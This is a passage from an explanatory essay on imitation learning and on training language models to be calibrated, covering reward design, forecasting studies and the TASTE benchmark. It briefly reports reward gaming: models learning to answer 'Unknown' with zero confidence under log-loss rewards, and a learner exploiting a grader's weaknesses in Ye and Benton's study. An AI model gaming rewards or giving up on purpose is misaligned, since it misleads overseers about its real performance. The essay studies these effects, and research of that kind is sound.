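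*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) avoids the need for advance records by keeping the expert available. The imitator ranks possible models of the expert by how well they explain the expert's past choices, and keeps the leading ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 70% to the doctor prescribing drug A and 30% to drug B, and another assigns 50% to each. The imitator prescribes A with 50% probability and B with 30%, and asks the doctor in the remaining 20% of cases. If the models disagree completely, as they do about the child's dose, it always asks.

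Each answer improves the ranking, so the imitator asks questions less often over time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the expert in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the limit on its probability is looser. This holds with high probability even if the world never resets after a mistake, whereas most of the other theory assumes that it does.

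The imitator was tested on a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in 20 trials. The proven limit on its requests for help is far higher, so it gives little idea of how many a real system would make. The proof also assumes that one of the candidate models describes the expert exactly. The designer must also decide how many models to take seriously, which means estimating how plausible the true one seemed at the start.

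### What disagreement misses

When the candidates disagree, the demonstrations don't determine what the expert would do, but the choice may not matter. If two antibiotics work equally well, candidates that prefer different ones will still disagree, and the case will go to a doctor even though the clone could have handled it.

Agreement can be misleading because the candidates all learned from the same data. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state. Clones trained on those runs all took that action too, so they never disagreed and never stopped. If every candidate for the car relies on the dashboard light, all of them will drive on towards the pedestrian. The clones from the hospital with the better monitor would agree on 93% in the new hospital, where a high reading looks ordinary. Goel and colleagues saw something similar when they shoved the walking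 robot once at the start of each run. The states that followed resembled the training states, and the algorithm closed none of the gap.

More varied candidates would help with some of these failures if at least one candidate picks up the right cue, but not with a mistake the expert makes consistently. Every candidate that fits the demonstrations will repeat that mistake. Both algorithms measure uncertainty about what the expert would do, and a consistent mistake creates no such uncertainty.

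Handing over the case also assumes that the person who receives it can judge it well. A doctor who has treated only adults may know little more than the clone about the right dose for a child. The doctor can look it up or call a paediatrician, but may instead choose the wrong dose with their usual confidence.

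## Whether training on outcomes calibrates language models

If an expert makes the same mistake consistently, the demonstrations don't show that it is a mistake. Training on more demonstrations won't reveal it, and neither will looking for disagreement among models trained to imitate the expert. Training on outcomes can, because it scores the learner's own answers against what proved true. Developers already train language models this way in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many of the resulting models are still badly overconfident, mainly because the usual scoring rewards correct answers and ignores the model's confidence.

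### Scoring the answer and scoring the confidence

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and states a confidence of q. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, its average reward is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

whatever q is. Stating 100% costs nothing, so training has no reason to remove false confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is then

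c − (q − c)²

and its average for the 60% question is

0.6 − 0.6 × (1 − q)² − 0.4 × q² = 1.2q − q²

Stating 100% now earns 0.20 on average, and stating 90% earns 0.27. The average reward reaches its maximum of 0.36 when the stated confidence q equals the true chance of being right, 0.6, where the derivative, 1.2 − 2q, is zero.

By the same algebra, an honest report on an answer that has probability p of being right earns p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the reward favours finding the best answer as well as reporting confidence honestly.

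Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model loses 0.24 on average for an honest attempt at the 60% question, but nothing for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to do this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions about short texts, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. The table shows how often it answered correctly.

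| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With log loss, an honest attempt at the 60% question earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the model does better by giving up. An attempt breaks even when the chance of being right is about 65%. With twice the Brier score, it breaks even at 50%, which fits the smaller drop in accuracy. During training the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, log loss lowered accuracy by only a few points, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

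Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error here means the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

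| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The correctness reward left an error of 37 points on similar questions, and 37% is also the share of those questions that the model got wrong. It must have been stating near-certainty about almost everything. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward nearly eliminated the error at a cost of about one point of accuracy. (The untrained model looks much worse here than the base models tested by Nakkiran and colleagues, probably because they inferred confidence from how often repeated answers agreed, instead of asking for a number.)

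Reasoning about uncertainty reduced the model's error, but scoring its confidence against outcomes reduced it far more. The model trained with the combined reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the analysis and the reward separately. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward for the same analysis lowered its error only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 3 points with the analysis and 9 when told to skip it.

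### Forecasting real events

Exam questions are an imperfect test of outcome training because the answers may already be in the model's pretraining data. Events that happen after that data was collected avoid this problem. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used such events to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

The training set consisted of 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and business, generated from news articles. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date, made four forecasts, and received the log score of each. A separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. The test set contained 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the test questions came from February 2025 or later, after the last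 training forecast.

| | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 17.3 | 0.247 | 21.8 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the same model | 0.248 | 18.6 | 0.239 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger untrained model | 0.226 | 17.0 | 0.211 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 6.0 | 0.179 | 10.4 |

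A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the untrained model did hardly better. Taking the median of several forecasts removed some random variation but did not improve calibration, as one would expect if the model's errors were mostly consistent. A model seven times the size was nearly as badly calibrated. Training on outcomes reduced the calibration error by more than half on both sets.

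In a second study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters, since in theory all such rules favour the same honest report. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions with five rules, keeping the data, the number of training steps and the other settings the same. They tested the copies on 965 held-out questions. Discrimination is on the usual scale, where 0.5 is chance.

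| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 11.0 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 4.3 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 5.4 | 0.735 |
| Rule that emphasises low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 | 0.737 |
| Rule that emphasises probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 | 0.737 |

The last rule improved calibration much less than the others, probably because it gives almost no weight to differences between high probabilities, so a model gains almost nothing by correcting 99% to 90%. The differences among the other four were small, and the main comparison used only one training run for each rule. When the team repeated the log and Brier runs, the small gaps in overall performance between the two rules varied from run to run.

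Training improved calibration a great deal but discrimination only a little. Models of the judge, by contrast, can rank cases better than the expert but keep the expert's consistent bias. A forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of test questions whose answer was yes, would also have been almost perfectly calibrated, but with a Brier score of 0.204.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Every evening their system collected about 500 questions due to be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. Each model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The next evening the system looked up the results, scored the forecasts with the Brier score and updated the model. Over eight days, three small open models became more accurate and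 better calibrated on a fixed set of 500 questions.

This resembles weather forecasting, where a clear result arrives every day, and it shows that a model can learn from its own forecasts as the results come in. But on average, 36% of the questions had no result available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Some of those events were reported late and others had been postponed or cancelled, so the models got less feedback on how often planned events don't go ahead. The models could also look up the odds on betting and forecasting sites, so part of what they learned may have been how far to trust those odds.

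Han and colleagues also describe earlier work that used older events. In one example, a 2025 study by Turtel and others, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on more than 110,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. The model became substantially more accurate, but it worked from information that others had collected, so the training did not improve its choice of what to look up.

### Why fine-tuning can look better than reinforcement learning

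Two other studies from 2026 seem to favour copying. In both, supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning did.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 common-sense questions or on 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 35,000 examples from a mix of tasks including mathematics and trivia. Both studies used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model attempts each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, using the largest of the three models from the first study.

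| | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Safe or unsafe prompts (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| Average of seven tasks (Xie and colleagues) | 16.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 |

Reinforcement learning made the models in the first study about 3 percentage points more accurate on average. Both teams think most of the small improvement in the models' calibration error came from this rise in accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises.

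The fine-tuning in these studies, however, relied on known outcomes rather than on imitating fallible experts. Yaldiz and colleagues trained on each question's correct label. Xie and colleagues did the same for the tasks with fixed options. For mathematics and trivia, they had the model write its own answers and kept only those that matched the answer key. They also trained it on a mixture of right and wrong answers to say whether each was correct.

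Fine-tuning also uses log loss, so with correct answers as the target it scores confidence against outcomes, as the log score did for the forecasters. The reinforcement learning in both studies used the same knowledge of the correct answers but gave only 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The comparison was therefore between two ways of scoring outcomes. Four kinds of training are easy to confuse here:

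| | Reward of 1 or 0 | Log loss or Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Target is the correct answer | Reinforcement learning in these two studies | Fine-tuning in these two studies, the combined reward, the trained forecasters |
| Target is the expert's answer | Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the expert | Behavioural cloning |

Training in the right column, unlike the left, creates an incentive for calibration about the target. The target itself differs between the bottom and top rows, even if the code and loss function are the same.

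The two studies show that reinforcement learning with a crude reward wastes information about outcomes. But even that comparison is confounded in the first study, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately while the others reasoned in writing first. Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the final answer token, and after written reasoning that token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was again almost certain of it.

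They then changed the training to push the final probability towards certainty after a right answer and towards an even split after a wrong one. This reduced the largest model's error on the common-sense questions from 14.8 points to 10.6. But the rule is not proper. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the average target is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would still be overconfident.

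To compare training on forecasts directly with training on outcomes, researchers would need questions that have both an expert or crowd forecast and a known result. One copy of a model would train on the forecasts and another on the results, using the same questions and scoring rule. None of the studies described here made this comparison, although forecasting websites record both kinds of data.

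The outcome-trained copy might not do better, because a single result is weak evidence of an event's probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the crowd's forecast is typically off by 5 percentage points. Estimating the chance that precisely from results would take about 84 similar events (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84). With little data and a good crowd, copying could therefore give better probabilities. But if the crowd is 5 points too high on all such questions, training on another 10,000 forecasts will not reduce the error, while another 10,000 results will bring it below half a point. The test would be most informative on questions where the crowd has a known bias.

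### What a better reward does not fix

Training with a proper scoring rule can correct a model's confidence only if the model produces different levels of confidence during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open models for their confidence on mathematics problems before any further training. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even for wrong answers.

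Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does, so it has trouble escaping from this starting point. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards any level of confidence is

(how often the model uses it) × (its average reward − the model's overall average)

If a model has a 60% chance of being right but gives its confidence as 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other, its average Brier loss is 0.36 when it answers 95% and 0.24 when it answers 60%. Training therefore pushes it towards 60%, but only about a twenty-fifth as strongly as if it gave the two figures equally often. After training with the combined reward, one model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

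Their solution is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times, then labelled each answer with a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers were labelled 80% and the wrong ones 30%, which still averages 60%. They also balanced the examples so that low confidence labels appeared as often as high ones, and trained the model on the reasoning only where the answer was right. With this fine-tuning, calibration error under the combined reward fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved. The confidence labels come from checked answers rather than from an expert, even though the fine-tuning resembles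 imitation.

Reinforcement learning can also make forecasts more extreme even when the reward is proper. Bereket and Leskovec reported in 2025 that GRPO causes overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. One possible cause is that GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If an event has a 60% chance and two attempts forecast 70% and 80%, the 70% forecast is better, with an average Brier loss of 0.25 compared with 0.28.

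But with two attempts, the division gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1 however small the gap between them. The 80% forecast comes out ahead whenever the event happens, so on average it receives

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

and the 70% forecast receives −0.2. The same happens with 80% and 90%, so training keeps pushing the forecasts towards 100%. Turtel and colleagues left out the division in both of their forecasting studies. In the comparison of scoring rules, they explain that they wanted to keep the incentives of the original score.

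A forecasting model's internal activity can also carry better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its forecasts. The model's answers were right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%. The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The probe's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence.

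The probe's calibration came from training on outcomes, and the probe was no better than the stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its results therefore don't show that the model was already well calibrated internally. A simple table that lowered stated confidence from 93% to 70% and from 75% to 44% might have achieved much of the same improvement. In a separate test on mathematics, with a model already trained for calibration, adjusting the stated confidence in roughly this way worked slightly better than the probe.

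Sarfati and colleagues also forced a larger forecasting model to answer without written reasoning. It gave the same answer as usual on 67% of the questions, and its confidence was nearly unchanged. Reasoning added only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. For this model at least, the written reasons seem to have had little to do with how confident it was, so improving a model's explanations may not improve its confidence.

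### Unfamiliar subjects

Several of the studies tested their models on questions outside the training set. The table shows calibration errors before and after training that scored confidence against outcomes. The row for Wang and colleagues includes their preparatory fine-tuning.

| Training | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
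| Safe or unsafe prompts (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 17 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| News forecasts (Turtel and colleagues) | 17 | 6 | 22 | 10 |
| Mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | 34 | 9 | 47 | 18 |
| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 39 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Questions on several paragraphs (Damani and colleagues) | 53 | 3 | 40 | 21 |

The error on unfamiliar questions fell in every row, so some of what the models learned about their own reliability carried over to subjects in which they had received no outcomes. This is encouraging because nobody can collect outcomes for every situation in advance. In all but the first row, though, the error remained larger than on familiar questions. It was smallest where the new questions were most like the old ones. In the second row, for example, the unfamiliar prompts still required the model to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Models trained on mathematics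 and tested on trivia still had errors of around 20 points. With an error that large, a diagnosis that a model gives a doctor with "80% confidence" might be right only about 60% of the time.

Damani and colleagues suggest that calibration carries over partly because the model learns to reason about uncertainty. This is plausible because some signs of a doubtful answer are similar across subjects. A model that has learned to lower its confidence when the relevant paragraph is missing can do the same when a patient's file lacks a test result. But outcomes from trivia questions contain no information about facts specific to medicine, such as how common a disease is or how often a particular symptom misleads. Similarly, outcomes from adult patients would not help a model choose a child's dose if children respond differently to the drug.

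Even a small change in the questions can worsen calibration. Sarfati and colleagues tested their forecasting model on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting. The model was still forecasting the news, but the questions differed in theme and format from those it had trained on. The calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 9.3 points to 17.8, and its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 0.758 to 0.587, not far above chance. The probe's error also rose, from 4.4 points to 14.0.

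## What can replace outcomes when none arrive

A committee that funds one of two research proposals may wait years to learn whether the project it chose produced anything useful, and it will never learn what the other would have produced. Many expert judgements are similarly hard to check, since nobody can look up whether a prison sentence was fair or an essay deserved its grade. Developers therefore can't score a learner's confidence against outcomes in these fields and need some other signal.

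### Telling the expert's action from the learner's own

A demonstration shows what the expert did but contains no worse action to compare it with. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the learner's own actions for the comparison. At each step of a demonstration, they have an untrained language model propose an action. If it differs from the expert's, they show the model both actions in random order and ask it to reason about which is better. The model receives a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and at most 0.1 for choosing its own. Nobody writes or grades the reasoning. They then train the model on the same demonstrations with ordinary behavioural cloning, and afterwards it acts without comparing options.

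The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on text-based household tasks, a simulated online shop and simulated science experiments. The figures are success rates, except in the last row, which gives an average score out of 100.

| Task | Cloning | Twice as much cloning | Comparison, then cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, familiar settings | 85.7 | 84.8 | 89.8 |
| Household, new settings | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
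| Online shopping | 28.0 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Science experiments | 21.9 | 22.0 | 32.9 |

Extra training time explains nearly all of the gain in the shop but none of the gains elsewhere. Another control trained a copy of the model to imitate the correct choice in the same pairs. After both copies were also trained with reinforcement learning on the tasks, the imitation-trained copy did slightly better than the other in new household settings and worse on the other three tests. The comparison stage also made the model harder to mislead. When the team inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action into its reasoning, it still chose the expert's action 51% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model.

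All of this assumes that the expert's action is the better one. Liu and colleagues state this assumption and argue that it is safe here because the experts were people or specialised programs and the untrained model had never practised the tasks. The demonstrations also came from successful runs, so their selection already depended on outcomes.

The assumption becomes riskier as the learner improves. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses is right 80% of the time, and an untrained model guesses. If their mistakes are independent, the doctor alone is right in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases and the model alone in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements. If the model starts out as good as the doctor, each is right alone in 16% of cases, so half of the rewards for siding with the doctor in a disagreement would go to the wrong diagnosis.

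Comparison could calibrate a model's confidence about which of two actions an expert would take, if training scored the confidence it states. Liu and colleagues reward only the choice. Comparison can't calibrate the probability of a disease, because a doctor can be right that one patient is likelier than another to have pneumonia whether their risks are 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

### Expert feedback on the learner's work

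An expert can also judge what the learner produces, much as an expert in DAgger shows what to do in the situations a cloned policy reaches. But reinforcement learning can require around 100,000 graded answers, which would be expensive to get from experts.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) reduced the number of expert judgements needed by training a grader to stand in for the expert. The learner first trains against the grader's scores. Then the expert comments on a sample of the learner's latest work, the grader learns from those comments, and the learner resumes training.

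The repeated feedback is necessary because the learner comes to exploit the grader's weaknesses. With a fixed grader, the expert's scores for the learner rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, while the learner continued to train on the grader's scores. Only new judgements from the expert could reveal this decline.

Ye and Benton tried the method on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for research projects on AI alignment. In both tasks, a stronger Claude model took the place of a human expert. The table compares each method with training directly on the expert's scores. It shows how much of that training's improvement the method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

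| How the grader learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Guidelines based on the expert's comments | 35%, with 50 times fewer | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's comments | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Guidelines helped with stories but were no better than plain instructions for experiment plans. Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks but still needed thousands of judgements. For stories, the fine-tuned version that used the fewest started with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. If a human expert spent ten minutes on each judgement, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

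The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only to predict scores became useless within 200 steps, because the learner was getting higher grades for work the expert judged no better. A grader that saw the comments but no scores did as well as one that saw both. This supports the view that learners need reasons, at least when the aim is to predict an expert's opinion.

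Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert. The model that stood in for the expert also gave the final marks. Nobody asked readers about the stories or carried out the planned experiments. If the expert has a weakness, such as a liking for elaborate plans that would fail in practice, a learner could exploit it just as it exploited the grader's weaknesses, and the expert's scores would keep rising. This kind of feedback can calibrate a learner's predictions of what the expert will think of its work, including work unlike anything the expert would produce, but it doesn't test whether the expert is right.

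### Consistency without an answer key

Psychologists have long had to identify experts when nobody knows the right answers. One proposal is to check whether people give similar judgements on similar cases and different judgements on different ones, as any good judge should. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call these "silver standards", in contrast to the gold standards of agreeing with the facts and obeying the laws of probability. They call the second silver standard discrimination, though in this sense it doesn't require knowing which cases turned out true.

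In a 1998 study, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for a repeated case differed by no more than 10 percentage points in 62% of comparisons, but by more than 20 points in 13%.

Inconsistency of this sort proves that there is an error without anyone knowing the truth. If a doctor gives the same file 40% one day and 70% the next, no single probability can be close to both, and the two estimates must be wrong by at least 15 points on average. Consistency provides no such guarantee in the other direction. Here are two doctors who each judge three patients twice:

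| Patient's true risk | Doctor A's estimates | Doctor B's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80%, 80% | 5%, 15% |
| 30% | 50%, 50% | 20%, 40% |
| 60% | 20%, 20% | 50%, 70% |

Doctor A repeats every judgement exactly and rates the highest and lowest patients 60 points apart. Doctor B's repeated judgements differ by 10 or 20 points, and the highest and lowest patients are 50 points apart on average. Doctor A does better on both silver standards but ranks the patients backwards. Doctor A's expected Brier score is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, while Doctor B's is 0.19.

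Consistency may still be a useful sign if real judges rarely resemble Doctor A. Mellers and colleagues tested this on "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in tournaments for predicting world events. In two surveys, they asked people to translate phrases such as "almost certain" and "doubtful", used in statements about the news, into probabilities. Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges than ordinary forecasters and students, and put more distance between the most extreme phrases. A combined score for consistency, separating cases and logical reasoning correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in one survey and 0.60 in the other. The separate skills correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.20 on average.

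Mellers and colleagues also cite research in which people first answered questions that tested the coherence of their probabilities. Giving the more coherent people extra weight made the group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. So consistency can help us decide whose judgement to trust before outcomes arrive. But superforecasters had spent years in tournaments that scored their predictions. Consistency could be a much weaker sign of accuracy in a profession that has never had such feedback, where people may have become consistent by learning the same mistaken rule.

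### Training on labels that fit together

A language model can apply a similar test to its own answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a model on labels it has chosen for itself, with no expert or answer key. The method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

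Here xᵢ is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and yᵢ is its label, true or false. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, resolves contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if U rises.

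Suppose the claims are "5 + 5 = 10", "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7". Labelling them true, false and true creates no contradiction, but neither does labelling them false, true and false, so logic alone can't determine which set of labels is correct. The model was trained on a lot of correct arithmetic, which makes the correct set easier for it to predict. The method therefore depends on truths that the model already learned from text.

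Training models on their own labels worked very well where the text was informative. On school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, these models were about as accurate as models trained on the correct labels. They were better at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless than models trained on labels from paid annotators. When asked which of two blog posts was written by a man, they were right about 80% of the time, the same as models trained on correct labels, while human annotators were right 60% of the time. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong.

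Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They imagined somebody who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its training connected good poetry with the sun. The method would miss an expert's unusual standard for the same reason, as well as a discovery that few people have written about.

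Shared mistakes are a harder problem because they can be coherent. A model trained only on medical books from 1700 would probably find "bleeding the patient reduces fever" easy to predict from the other claims in those books. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether the trained models' confidence was accurate too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the agreement among a base model's repeated answers was a good measure of confidence, but they tested this on questions that the training text mostly answers correctly. The text can't contain the answer for a research idea that nobody has tried.

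### Agreement about research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge such ideas in AI safety research, which often aims to reduce risks from systems that don't exist yet. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

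When a researcher initially preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with "strong" confidence, but below 50% for the rest. The researchers' confidence therefore helped predict whether colleagues would agree with them.

Baig and colleagues built the test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and every other model's results were consistent with guessing. The 60% is only just distinguishable from chance, and because the 92 pairs share 50 proposals, they provide less evidence than 92 separate comparisons.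 Fable 5's score rose with the amount of reasoning it was allowed, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

The models erred partly by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Models that saw examples often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which might raise agreement without improving judgement of research.

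A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, and it applies as much to the researchers' judgements, which served as the standard, as to the models, since a rushed opinion is a poor guide to what an expert would conclude after a week's work.

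The bigger limitation is that *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows whether the experts were right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better. If two researchers agree on 77% of pairs, one of them is wrong on each of the other 23%. On the 77%, they may both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose a point every time it correctly disagreed with them, and its score would look the same as that of a model with worse judgement.

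Other tests of research judgement have related problems. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 real proposals, many more than *TASTE*, but takes its labels from reviewers' opinions. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations instead of using expert ratings. Citations are closer to an outcome because they come after the judgement. But they arrive late and partly reflect fashion, and a proposal that nobody pursued will never have any.

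The discussions recorded in *TASTE* suggest that some disagreements between researchers could be checked against real outcomes. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 21% came from researchers giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which no experiment would settle. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. If researchers wrote down those expectations as probabilities, a small experiment could check some of them within weeks, even if the proposal's overall value stayed unknown for years.
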